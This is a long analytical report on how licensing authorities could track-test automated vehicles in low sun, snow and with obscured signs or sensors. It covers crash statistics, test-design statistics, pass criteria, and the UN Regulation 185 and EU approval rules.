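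Cycling UK's *‘Dazzling sun’ deaths on Britain’s roads disproportionately affect vulnerable road users* (2022) reports that crashes involving dazzling sun in Britain killed 28 people a year and injured 2,876 between 2017 and 2021. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 74% of the dead but 35% of the injured. Road Safety GB's *Low winter sun can pose a real hazard to drivers* (2022) reports 19 deaths among 2,369 casualties in 2021, below the ten-year average of about 3,340 casualties.

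Police often have only the driver's word that the sun was to blame, and a driver who has hit a cyclist has a reason to blame it. The records also describe human drivers, whose vision differs from a vehicle's sensors. A lidar may detect a pedestrian whom a dazzled driver would miss, but a driver can block glare with a sun visor, which a camera cannot do. An authority can therefore use crash records to decide when, where and with which road users to test, but not to predict how often an automated vehicle will fail. The records do not help with hidden signs, because none of these counts lists crashes involving them separately.

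### Ten candidates

The table applies the criteria to a vehicle that drives all year in a city with snowy winters. The frequencies and harms are rough judgements, and the answers would be different for a city without snow.

| Condition | How often | Harm of a miss | Known failures | Faithful staging | Where to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in front of a low sun | Most clear days | Severe | Crashes on roads | Good, with the real sun | Track |
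| Traffic light in front of a low sun | Most clear days, on some streets | Severe | Hardly tested | Good, but only briefly | Track and simulation |
| Half-covered stop sign | Rare, but can last for months | Severe | Yes, with other signs | Good, with a cut branch | Track |
| Snow-plastered stop sign | Some days each winter | Severe | Hardly tested | Good, with real snow | Track |
| Overgrown speed-limit sign | Common in summer | Usually mild | Yes | Good | Road |
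| Light snowfall | Common in winter | Moderate | Few | Poor with snow guns | Road |
| Heavy snowfall | A few days a year | Severe | Hardly tested | Poor with snow guns | Track, in natural snow |
| Snow-covered lane markings | Common in winter | Severe at speed | Yes | Good, with natural snow | Track |
| Sensors partly blocked by ice or slush | Common in winter | Severe | Yes | Good | Track |
| Snowbanks that change the shape of a street | Common after ploughing | Moderate | Possibly | Fair | Simulation, then track |

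A pedestrian in front of a low sun is the first condition to reproduce, because exposure is frequent, the results are deadly and track tests have barely covered it. Headlamp glare at night is a poor substitute. A working draft of Euro NCAP's list of variations includes low sun in most scenarios, but in many of them it allows oncoming headlamps at night instead. The glare section of Euro NCAP's instructions to test laboratories, *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2025), concerned pedestrians at night. The section's heading in the July 2026 edition no longer mentions night. When Perez and colleagues tested a camera and a radar on a track in the dark, the camera detected far less than by day and the radar was unaffected. But a camera gets too little light in the dark and too much from a low sun, so it could cope with either condition and fail in the other.

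A traffic light lines up with the low sun at a distance that changes within minutes. If the light is 5 metres above the road and the camera 1.3 metres, a sun 5° above the horizon is directly behind the light when the car is 42 metres away. Four minutes later, at the equinox at 42° north, the sun is about 0.7° lower and the car has to be 50 metres away. To keep the distance at 42 metres, testers would have to lower the light by half a metre and shift it half a metre sideways before each run. An adjustable mast makes this practical for a few runs an evening. Engineers can use a simulator, or a lamp on a robot arm, to cover other angles.

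Covered stop signs should be reproduced on a track because cars rarely meet them on the road and missing one is dangerous. Overgrown speed-limit signs can be tested on public roads, since a long drive passes many of them and reading one late usually does little harm. Road driving also shows how common these signs are, which track testing cannot do.

Light snowfall is also suited to testing on roads, for similar reasons. A specialist can supervise the vehicle, and a snowy city provides plenty of real snow. Waymo reports driving tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It uses closed courses for extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice.

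It is harder to decide where to test vehicles in heavy snowfall. Snow guns imitate it badly, snowflakes are also complicated to simulate, and testing pedestrian detection on a public road in such weather would be dangerous. The best option is to keep dummies and equipment ready at a track in a snowy region and wait for a storm. A maker that applies for a licence in April may have to use results from the previous winter, which are only useful if it has not changed the vehicle much since.

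Track tests should reproduce buried lane markings and partly blocked sensors, because both have caused clear failures in the FHWA's tests and on a track the vehicle can leave its lane without hitting anyone. Testers should leave heaters and washers on while they build up ice on the sensors, since the vehicle will use both on the road. They should also make some runs with a heater disconnected, to check whether the vehicle detects that its sensors are no longer clear.

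Snowbanks are the best candidate for simulation. The main concern is how far they shift the vehicle's estimate of its position, which depends mostly on shapes that are easy to calculate. Engineers can add a half-metre bank of snow to lidar scans recorded in summer and repeat the calculation for thousands of streets. They can then build the few worst cases on a track to check the simulation.

### Combinations

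Low sun on a wet road is even more dangerous if a pedestrian is standing in shadow, because the road shines and the pedestrian is dark. Testers can stage this with a water truck, a dummy and an articulated lorry. For example, if the sun is 8° high and 10° to the left of the lane, they can park a lorry 4 metres high along the left edge of the lane, with its rear at the crossing point. An adult dummy that walks out just behind the lorry then stays in shadow for the first 2.7 metres. The approaching car has a clear view of the dummy throughout, and the sun still shines over the lorry into the car's camera.

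There are far too many combinations to stage them all. Consider a test with these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Sun | High, low ahead, low behind |
| Road | Dry, wet, snow-covered |
| In the air | Nothing, rain, snow |
| Obstacle | Pedestrian in light, pedestrian in shadow, stopped car |
| Speed | 30, 50 or 80 km/h |
| Sensors | Clean, partly blocked |

Five factors with three levels each and one with two make 3⁵ × 2 = 486 combinations, and 324 of these need a low sun. At about 20 runs an evening, testing each low-sun combination ten times would take 162 clear evenings. Leaving out the combinations that hardly ever occur would shorten the testing, but not enough. Consumer tests have a similar problem even in good weather. Palao and colleagues describe a test in which the car ahead brakes. It used to have four cases, but now has eleven combinations of speeds and seven points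 of impact, which make up to 77 cases without glare.

Pairwise testing can cut the number by including every pair of settings together in at least one test. For the factors above, 18 well-chosen tests are enough. They would include low sun ahead with a wet road, and a wet road with a pedestrian in shadow, but not necessarily all three at once. Three factors with three settings each have 27 combinations, and 18 tests can cover at most 18 of them. Engineers therefore have to add tests for any missing combination of three that they already suspect is dangerous.

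Euro NCAP randomly chooses which variations in how drivers and other road users behave to test. According to Palao and colleagues, the carmaker first predicts how its car will perform. The laboratory then draws one variation at random for each scenario and checks whether the car does at least as well as predicted. Because the carmaker doesn't know which variation the laboratory will draw, it has to prepare for all of them. But this method never tests two variations together. An authority could draw combinations instead.

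The draw doesn't have to give every combination the same chance. An authority can test dangerous combinations more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, as Mcity's team does with dangerous traffic. Suppose that low sun on a wet road accounts for 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians but 10% of the track runs. Each of those runs then gets a weight of 0.1 / 10 = 0.01. If the vehicle misses the dummy in 8 of the 20 such runs in a programme of 200, they add

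8 × 0.01 / 200 = 0.0004

to the estimated failure rate, or 4 missed pedestrians in every 10,000 encounters. An unweighted draw of 200 runs would probably not have included the combination at all.

Simulation can help engineers choose which combinations to stage. They could simulate all 486, then stage the ten that the simulator rates worst and, to check the simulator, ten picked at random from those it rates safe. If the vehicle fails in one of the random ten on the track, the simulator's rating was wrong, and engineers should trust its other safe ratings less.

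### At the edge of the operational design domain

A vehicle whose ODD excludes snow may still need a test in snow, because snow can begin in the middle of a trip. Suppose a company stops accepting new rides as soon as snow starts, and one of its cars still has 20 minutes to drive. If snow falls at two centimetres an hour, about seven millimetres will have fallen by the time the car arrives, enough to hide the lane markings. This can happen even in a warm climate. Waymo gives the example of New Orleans, which recently had a snowfall expected there once in 100 years.

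*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several driverless cars caused traffic jams in the city on 18 November because they could not get through streets flooded by a storm. Waymo suspended the service that day because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026). *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that five days later the company withdrew its cars before the next storm arrived.

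Withdrawing cars early is safer, but it depends on the forecast. Waymo had already said its cars could handle rain, and the flooding stopped them, so a rule based on rain alone might not have kept them off those streets. Stopping was perhaps the right decision for each car, but it still blocked the road. An edge test therefore has to examine both whether the vehicle stops and where.

The same problem could arise with snow this winter. Waymo began opening driverless rides to the public in Denver in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo says it sets guidelines on when its cars will operate based on local conditions, and that each car shares the weather data it gathers with the rest of the fleet. A track test can show what a single car does with its own sensors when the guidelines or the shared data are wrong.

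Testers would start the vehicle on a clear, dry road and have it drive into snow, since that is where the FHWA's camera car went wrong. The track should include a junction, a narrow stretch with no shoulder, and a safe place to pull over further on. A vehicle that stops at once in the middle of the junction has detected the snow but not stopped somewhere safe. Testers should repeat the test with a soft dummy car following behind to simulate traffic.

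The maker also has to state the limits of the ODD precisely. Waymo describes snow as ranging from a light dusting to a complete whiteout, with slush, ice and snowbanks adding further complications, so "no snow" is too vague to test. If the stated limit is one centimetre an hour, testers need runs above and below it, because a vehicle that continues in two centimetres an hour is driving outside its ODD, while one that stops for a few flakes will hold up traffic for no reason. Testers should wait for natural snow for these runs.

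Track tests can also help to set the limits of a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. In *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness*, Rampilla, Freistuhler and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype before it drove on rural roads in Ohio, mainly to find the ODD in which it was safe. The human operator then used these limits as guidelines for when to switch the system on and off. A driverless car has no operator to apply such guidelines, so its software or the people who run the fleet must do so.

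### Adding what the roads reveal

Any list of test conditions that an authority draws up will omit some that vehicles later meet on public roads. Nuro (2025), a self-driving technology company, describes using a closed course in Las Vegas that opened in 2021. Its engineers rearrange the course when the company's fleet meets a new difficulty on the road. They also test new behaviours and software improvements there before trying them in traffic. They stage situations such as pedestrians stepping out from hidden places at night, roadworks, broken traffic signals and altered lane markings.

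Nuro does not mention low sun or snow. Las Vegas has plenty of low sun but very little snow, so a course there would suit only some of the tests in the table. The account also doesn't explain how Nuro decides which difficulties to stage, or how many it has staged. A company can use its own judgement to choose them, but an authority that tests several makers needs a rule that all the makers can see.

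Such a rule could start from an incident. Engineers replay the vehicle's recordings to find the cause, because a car that braked late at sunset may have had a software fault unrelated to the sun. If the condition caused the failure, the authority applies the five criteria to it. If it belongs on a track, testers stage it in several versions. A flooded-street test, for example, needs both water shallow enough for a car to cross and water that is too deep. Otherwise, makers may program their vehicles to stop at every puddle. The test then stays on the list for other makers' vehicles, which may have the same weakness.

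An authority doesn't have to wait for incidents before choosing which conditions to reproduce. Sivak and Schoettle illustrated their 2015 paper with a fallen power line and a flooded road, two scenes that a computer might find hard to recognise.

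## How many runs are needed, and what counts as a pass?

Seven runs is the standard number in the FHWA's winter tests, but a vehicle that fails one time in three could still complete seven runs without a failure. More runs in each test condition give better assurance, but they add much less if they all take place on one afternoon in the same snow. The most useful pass criterion is whether the vehicle detects an obstacle early enough to stop. Stopping on snow can take twice the distance it takes on a dry road.

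### What a clean record proves

Suppose a vehicle has the same probability p of succeeding in every run, and the runs are independent, so one result gives no clue to the next. Its chance of succeeding n times in a row is pⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if it would give a result this good less than 5% of the time. The lowest success rate that they cannot rule out is then

p = 0.05^(1/n)

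If some runs fail, the calculation also has to include every order in which the successes and failures could occur. For six successes in seven runs, the lowest rate is the value of p that solves 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ = 0.05.

| Runs | Failures | Lowest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 65% |
| 7 | 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% |

A vehicle that succeeds in six of seven runs, as the FHWA's lidar prototype did when keeping its lane in tyre ruts, probably has a true success rate above 48%. But the authority has to allow for the possibility that it was lucky.

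*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives a shortcut for rare failures. The number of failure-free trials must be at least −ln(α)/p, where α is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion and p is now the highest tolerable failure rate. With α at 5%, this is about 3/p. Showing that a vehicle misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a miss, or 150 evenings at 20 runs an evening.

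No track test could cover enough miles to support a claim about death rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses a calculation by RAND, an American research organisation, that it would take nearly 5 billion miles of driving to show that a fleet has 20% fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. At that lower rate, about 43 people would die during those miles. A Bayesian method, which also counts evidence from before the drive, requires substantially fewer miles if nobody dies, but still an enormous number.

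### Should one bad run be allowed?

Carmakers asked NHTSA to accept five successes in seven runs, or three in five, in its new standard for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) and kept the requirement that a car avoid the target in every run. It explained that an older braking standard allows repeats because human test drivers need several attempts to get the best performance from the brakes, whereas in the new tests the car brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal.

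The table shows how often vehicles of different quality would pass under three rules.

| True success rate | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 3% | almost never |
| 90% | 97% | 48% | 0.2% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 93% | 55% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 94% |

A vehicle that hits the dummy in four runs out of ten has a good chance of passing the 5-of-7 rule, so NHTSA was right to reject that rule for pedestrian tests. But a rule that allows no failures also has a weakness, because it gets harder to pass as runs are added. Mcity's Driver Licensing Test allows no collisions, and Liu and colleagues simulated it with 2,169 runs. A vehicle with a 0.1% chance of crashing in each run would have only about an 11% chance of passing.

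The carmakers' trade association complained that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once. Conversely, a maker could keep trying until its vehicle passes. A vehicle that succeeds in 65% of runs has about a 5% chance of succeeding seven times in a row, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts at the test. The authority should fix the number of runs in advance and count every attempt.

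### Sixty runs in the same snow

NHTSA also rejected repeats on the grounds that they would not average out several things the carmakers had listed as affecting a result, including the track surface, the aim of the headlamps and the differences between a dummy and a person. It said these hardly vary between runs in the same place with the same dummy. A long series of passes deserves less weight for the same reason.

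Suppose a vehicle passes every run on nine snowy days out of ten, but fails every run on the tenth because wet snow sticks to its cameras. If testers make 59 runs on a single snowy day, the vehicle has a 90% chance of passing them all. If they make one run on each of 59 snowy days, the chance is 0.2%.

No track can spare 59 snowy days, but testers can estimate what a compromise is worth. If they make n runs in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the number of independent runs that would be about as informative is

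n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, 60 runs on one afternoon give about as much evidence as 5 independent runs, while the same 60 spread over 20 afternoons give about as much as 43. The 0.2 is invented, but testers could estimate the real value by comparing how much results vary within a day and between days. According to Boyapati and colleagues, the FHWA made its runs in tyre ruts on the afternoons of 3 and 4 February 2021, so even a perfect score there would have been weaker evidence than the formula for independent runs implies.

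Testers can also vary the conditions within an afternoon by changing the snow depth, the speed, the lane or the dummy's clothes. To find how much of a sign a vehicle needs to see, they can cover 10% more of the sign after each success and 10% less after each failure. Most of the runs will then fall near the point where the vehicle succeeds half the time. Twenty runs like this locate that point, whereas 20 runs with the sign half covered show only whether it lies above or below 50% coverage.

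If testers draw snow depths at random and the vehicle succeeds in all 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that it would succeed at least 95% of the time across the whole mixture of depths. The vehicle could still fail every time in the deepest 5% of the snow, so testers need a separate group of runs there.

### What to measure

| Measure | Possible pass mark | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detection distance | Longer than the stopping distance | A vehicle that detects a pedestrian but does not brake |
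| Reading a sign in time | Early enough to obey it without braking hard | A vehicle that took the sign from its map |
| Staying in lane | Within 2.8 feet of the intended path, as in the FHWA's winter tests | A vehicle that follows the edge of the ploughed snow |
| Stopping before the target | No contact | A vehicle that stopped with a few centimetres to spare |
| Degradation detection | A response early enough for the driver to take over or the vehicle to stop | False alarms in good conditions |

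A car fails NHTSA's braking standard if it touches the target. Toyota and Volkswagen asked the agency to allow contact at low speeds, such as up to 10 km/h. It refused, partly because a pedestrian hit at 5 mph or less has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious one. "No contact" is a sensible minimum for a licence too, and testers can check it without any data from the maker. But a car that stops ten metres short and one that nearly touches the dummy both pass, and on snow the difference between them may be luck.

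### Detecting an obstacle in time to stop

A vehicle's stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between detecting the obstacle and braking, and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle travels 10 metres before it brakes and 33 while braking, or 43 metres in all.

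*muSync-GS* (2026), a study that generates driving videos with realistic road hazards, puts the friction coefficient of new snow at 0.20 to 0.25. At the upper figure, the vehicle can decelerate at about 2.5 metres per second squared (the coefficient multiplied by gravitational acceleration). It now needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop, or 112 metres at the lower figure. On a wet road, for which *VLM-CASE* (2026) assumes a coefficient of 0.4 in its simulated driving tests, it needs about 61 metres. Low sun on a wet road is therefore doubly difficult, because glare shortens the detection distance and water lengthens the stopping distance.

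Falling snow has the same double effect. Heavy snow cuts the range of the lidar in the earlier example from 200 metres to about 97, and the spare distance at 20 metres per second drops from 157 metres to 7. On the most slippery new snow, the vehicle would detect a large obstacle 15 metres too late.

The vehicle can make up for this by slowing down. If it detects an obstacle at distance D, the highest speed at which it can stop in time is

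v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aD)

| Detection distance | Highest safe speed, dry road | Highest safe speed, new snow |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 46 km/h | 32 km/h |
| 40 m | 69 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 90 m | 108 km/h | 72 km/h |

*Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) applies the same principle to human drivers. It calculates the highest speed at which a driver could stop within the visible distance, using grip and visibility data from roadside weather stations and adding a safety gap. For licensing, a pass mark that ties speed to detection distance is better than a fixed detection distance, which would fail a vehicle whose sensors reach only 40 metres ahead but which travels at a sensible 40 km/h.

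Testers should record detection distance separately from where the vehicle stops. The braking distance from 20 metres per second is about 20 metres longer at a friction coefficient of 0.20 than at 0.25. The same vehicle could therefore detect the dummy at the same point on two days but stop in time on only one of them. Measuring the grip before each session would show how much it affected the result.

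Recording distances also reduces the number of runs. Suppose a vehicle needs to detect the dummy from at least 90 metres away, and in ten independent runs it does so at 120 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. For ten runs, statistical tables give a factor of 2.91, and 120 − 2.91 × 10 is about 91 metres. Testers can be 95% confident that the vehicle would detect the dummy from at least that far away in 95% of such runs. If they recorded only whether each run was a pass or a failure, they would need 59 runs to support the same claim. The method assumes that the distances follow a bell curve, so a run in which the vehicle never detects the dummy should count as a failure whatever the average. It also depends on the maker's record of when detection happened, which testers can partly check against the moment the brakes came on.

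### Slowing, refusing and handing back control

The FHWA planned to treat handing control back to the driver as an undesirable result in its lane-keeping runs, but it also expected a car to do this when conditions were outside the car's operational design domain. Boyapati and colleagues could leave this conflict unresolved because they were not passing or failing the cars. A licensing authority has to use the maker's declared limits to decide, before each run, whether the car should keep control or hand it back.

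In this invented example, three vehicles each make 20 runs inside their ODD and 20 outside it:

| | Inside: completed | Inside: refused | Inside: unsafe | Outside: stopped safely | Outside: drove on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Q | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| R | 18 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

Vehicle P never drove anywhere, yet it would get a perfect score if the authority counted only dangerous behaviour, while Q would win if only completed runs counted. Only R does well on both, so the authority needs one pass mark for completing runs inside the ODD and another for stopping safely outside it. Testers should mix the two kinds of run in an order unknown to the maker. NHTSA's braking standard similarly includes two false-activation tests, in which a car must not brake hard for something harmless.

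Regulators can also remove the reward for refusing to drive by limiting the licence to the conditions in which the vehicle completed its runs. A vehicle that refuses to drive in snow then gets a licence that excludes snow.

A vehicle that slows down needs a different check, because it could pass almost any stopping test by crawling at 10 km/h. On new snow, a vehicle that detects obstacles 60 metres away can safely drive at up to 58 km/h. Slowing to 45 km/h gives it a margin, but slowing to 10 km/h mostly creates a hazard for the traffic behind. The maker could declare a minimum speed for each condition, and testers could check that the vehicle drives at least that fast on a clear lane.

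Handing back control should count as safe only if the driver has time to respond. In one of the FHWA's night runs, on a wet road with lamp glare, a car stopped steering where a lane line disappeared and displayed "driver input required". Boyapati and colleagues calculate that without the driver, it would have left the road in less than a second. That run should fail even though the car issued an alert.

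NHTSA's standard also requires a car to warn its driver when blocked sensors reduce its automatic braking below the required performance. Carmakers asked for a procedure to test this, but the agency declined to add one. An authority that wanted to score how well cars detect blocked sensors would have to write its own procedure, stating how much ice to apply and how soon the warning must appear.

### The careful human driver as a standard

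New UN rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026), but this requirement does not give testers a number. An earlier regulation for motorway driving, UN Regulation 157, came closer. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation uses two mathematical models of a driver to sort three types of traffic event into preventable and unpreventable cases. The vehicle has to avoid a crash in the preventable ones.

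A model like this would need different settings for snow. In one of Mcity's simulated left-turn cases, the vehicle had to brake at more than 4.3 metres per second squared to avoid another car. That is possible on dry asphalt but not on new snow, where even a perfect driver would crash without slowing down beforehand. A fair model of a careful driver in snow therefore has to include how fast the driver chooses to go as well as how they react.

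In glare, the human standard could be too lenient, because dazzled drivers do hit pedestrians and a vehicle that only matched them would too. An absolute pass mark seems better for pedestrians and stop signs. The vehicle would always have to be able to stop within the distance at which it detects them. Human results would still help check that the test is neither impossible nor trivial.

The existing track tests provide no results for human drivers in snow or glare. The FHWA compared each vehicle's winter runs with its own runs on a dry road. Mcity's test was limited to fair weather and used human braking data from ordinary traffic. An authority could collect such results by having ordinary licensed drivers alternate runs with the self-driving vehicle on the same track as the sun goes down, without telling the drivers when a dummy will appear.

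To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% failure rate from a 10% one this way, testers would need about 430 runs by people and another 430 by the vehicle. Comparing distances takes fewer runs. If results typically vary by 15 metres, about 35 runs each are enough to detect an average difference of 10 metres.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* assumes that a human driver takes one second to react, and calculates that the driver needs 26 metres to stop from 30 mph on dry asphalt, or 51 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.25. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle that reacts in half a second can detect a pedestrian 10 metres later than the driver and still stop at the same place. If glare makes the vehicle detect the pedestrian 30 metres later than the driver, it performs worse despite its faster reaction.

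### When an update requires a retest

A track result applies only to the software version used in the test. An update to perception, camera exposure, braking or degradation detection should require at least a partial retest, as should a new sensor or a different windscreen. Changes that don't affect driving, such as a new booking screen for passengers, should not require a retest.

Repeating every test after every update would be impractical, because the 59 runs for a single low-sun condition take about three clear evenings. If testers save the raw sensor data from each run, much of the checking can happen indoors. The maker feeds the recordings to the new software and compares its detection distance in each run with the old version's. If the new version detects the dummy later in 45 of 60 recordings, the authority has good reason to ask for a new track test. Recordings cannot show what a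 camera would have captured with different exposure settings, or how the vehicle would have moved if it had braked earlier, so updates that change exposure or braking still need real runs.

The retest should include conditions that the update was not meant to affect. A stricter filter for snowflakes, for instance, could make a lidar miss distant pedestrians on a clear day.

If a maker changes its perception software in May, the retest in natural snow has to wait for winter. The authority could suspend permission to drive in snow until then, which would have little effect on the maker in summer and give it a reason to finish major updates before the first snowfall.

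How many earlier runs still count after an update depends on what the update changed. Suppose a vehicle had 59 clean runs before an update and has had seven since. If the update changed only the booking screen, all 66 runs count, and the lowest success rate that testers cannot rule out is still above 95%. If it replaced the perception software, only the seven recent runs count, and that rate drops to 65%.

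## What do licensing rules require now, and should they prescribe these tests?

The newest international rules require makers to show that an automated driving system is safe, partly through track tests, but they largely leave the content of those tests to makers and authorities. EU rules list low sun as a hazard but set no standard test for it. The EU has prescribed tests with covered sensors and hard-to-see objects, but only for cars that park themselves. Many regulators rely instead on the maker's safety case. Prescribed tests and safety cases have different weaknesses, so a good rule would probably use both.

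### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADSs). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, most of which issue type approvals and recognise one another's. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, write such rules into their own law.

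UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 is taking longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation has a weaker effect. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should begin the process of adopting some or all of it, but may decline if it explains why in writing.

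The two versions have the same core requirements. The maker must have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, which auditors check. It must also write a safety case and support it with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. It must show that its test environments, including its simulators, are credible. Once the vehicles are in service, it must monitor them and report on their performance. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes the safety case as the draft's central element.

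A maker might claim that its robotaxi will not hit pedestrians in low sun. It could argue that the lidar still detects people when the camera's pixels saturate, and that the vehicle slows down when it detects glare. Its evidence might be 5,000 simulated approaches, 60 runs on a track and a year of road data. An assessor could ask how low the sun was during the track runs, whether the simulator reproduces lens flare, and what happens if spray dirties the lidar while the camera is saturated.

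In comments to NHTSA, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) said the draft requires a vehicle to detect and respond to relevant objects, obey traffic rules, prevent collisions, and stop safely if necessary at the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). These requirements apply in snow and low sun if the ODD includes them. But a maker and an authority could still disagree about how low the sun must be in a test, or how many runs are enough.

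The UN negotiators left such details open on purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, the university's head of safe autonomy, welcomed "uniform performance requirements and testing". Even if the performance requirements are uniform, two authorities could still run very different tests.

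Licensing authorities might not run any of these tests themselves. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, pointed out that the draft global regulation makes an authority's confirmatory tests optional and does not precisely define the scenarios to test. One country could therefore test a vehicle driving towards the sunset, while another only reviews the maker's documents.

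This could matter across borders, because countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals. If an authority in a country with almost no snow approved a robotaxi for snowy cities, relying on the maker's own winter data, a northern country would normally have to accept the approval, although no authority had watched the vehicle drive in snow. The northern country's main protection would be any conditions its own law lets it place on the service.

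The UN forum's guidance on the rules is unlikely to close this gap. GlobalAutoRegs lists the topics of the November 2026 version, which include driving in critical situations, test environments and the structure of safety cases, but none specific to weather or light. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the May draft explained how to define an ODD and approach confirmatory testing, but introduced no new obligations. Such guidance could recommend a test in low sun but not require one.

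Amendments could prescribe these tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase of its work, and that Britain has already identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. The UN working party on automated vehicles has also set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios. If a vehicle fails in slush in Norway, the exchange could help an authority in Canada recreate the same situation.

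Some other proposals would also affect track tests. Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Such a system may not produce a separate list of detected pedestrians, so testers might not be able to get a detection distance from its records. They could still measure when the vehicle brakes and where it stops.

Britain has suggested ways to approve an ADS as a separate unit that a supplier could sell for several vehicle types. This would avoid repeated assessments, but a glare result from one car might not hold in another with a different windscreen or camera position. The suggestion includes validation in vehicles, and the low-sun test would be a good one to repeat in each of them.

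### What European approval requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a defined area or along a fixed route. It covers robotaxis, shuttles and automated parking.

The regulation mentions light and weather in several definitions. Critical scenarios, which lead the vehicle to take emergency action, can involve conditions such as "low sunlight glaring cameras" and heavy rain. The definition of operational safety includes hazards from missed or false detections and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. The regulation also recognises that a vehicle may respond to bad weather by driving more slowly, stopping safely or using remote help.

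Low sun only partly fits the definition of a critical scenario. The definition describes edge cases as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, but the sun is low on every clear day. Glare probably belongs under weaknesses in the system, which the definition also covers. A maker that treats low sun as an emergency might design its vehicle to stop, and a robotaxi that stops in traffic every clear evening would be useless and hazardous. An authority should therefore also check that the vehicle can drive normally in low sun.

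The regulation requires the authority to carry out or witness some physical tests and to choose their parameters. The maker must show that the vehicle copes with adverse conditions. If the tests leave out a condition inside the ODD, the maker must satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safe in it. The authority ignores scenarios outside the ODD.

An authority can therefore require a test in low sun or with a covered sign, but it doesn't have to. Suppose a maker applies in May to run shuttles all year in Helsinki. The authority could wait for natural snow, exclude snow from the approval for now, or accept the maker's data from last winter. An authority elsewhere might choose differently, because the regulation sets no minimum amount of evidence.

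It is sensible to leave scenarios outside the ODD out of most tests. For example, there is no need to test whether a shuttle in Seville can follow a snow-covered lane. But snow can start during a trip. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the maker to explain how its design keeps the vehicle safe when conditions exceed the ODD. An authority should test whether that design works when snow starts to fall, even if it skips every other snow test.

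The regulation also defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle that drives very well in clear weather could therefore meet the standard despite doing badly in glare, like Vehicle A in the earlier invented example. The reference to comparable situations may allow an authority to judge glare separately, but a minimum standard for each condition would require it to.

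EU countries can still regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport after approval. A city with hard winters might get extra safeguards through its national rules, even if the authority that approved a vehicle never saw it in snow.

### Covered sensors in a car park

The EU has already written fixed perception tests for one kind of ADS. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. Until then, makers of fully automated vehicles had relied on a scheme that allowed only 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The Commission lifted this limit for parking systems, but considered additional safety requirements and a set of test scenarios necessary to do so.

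Two of these tests come close to the conditions that matter in snow and glare. In one, while the car is driving, testers cover the sensors that monitor its path, and the car must react safely. In the other, they place objects at random in its path to expose the sensors' limits, such as objects that contrast weakly with the background or have a very uniform or reflective surface.

Another test cuts the data connection to a sensor. This simulates a broken sensor rather than a working one whose view is obscured, a distinction that ISO's safety standards also make. A car might easily pass this test but fail one with an obscured sensor, because software can detect a missing signal within a fraction of a second, whereas a camera covered with slush still sends images.

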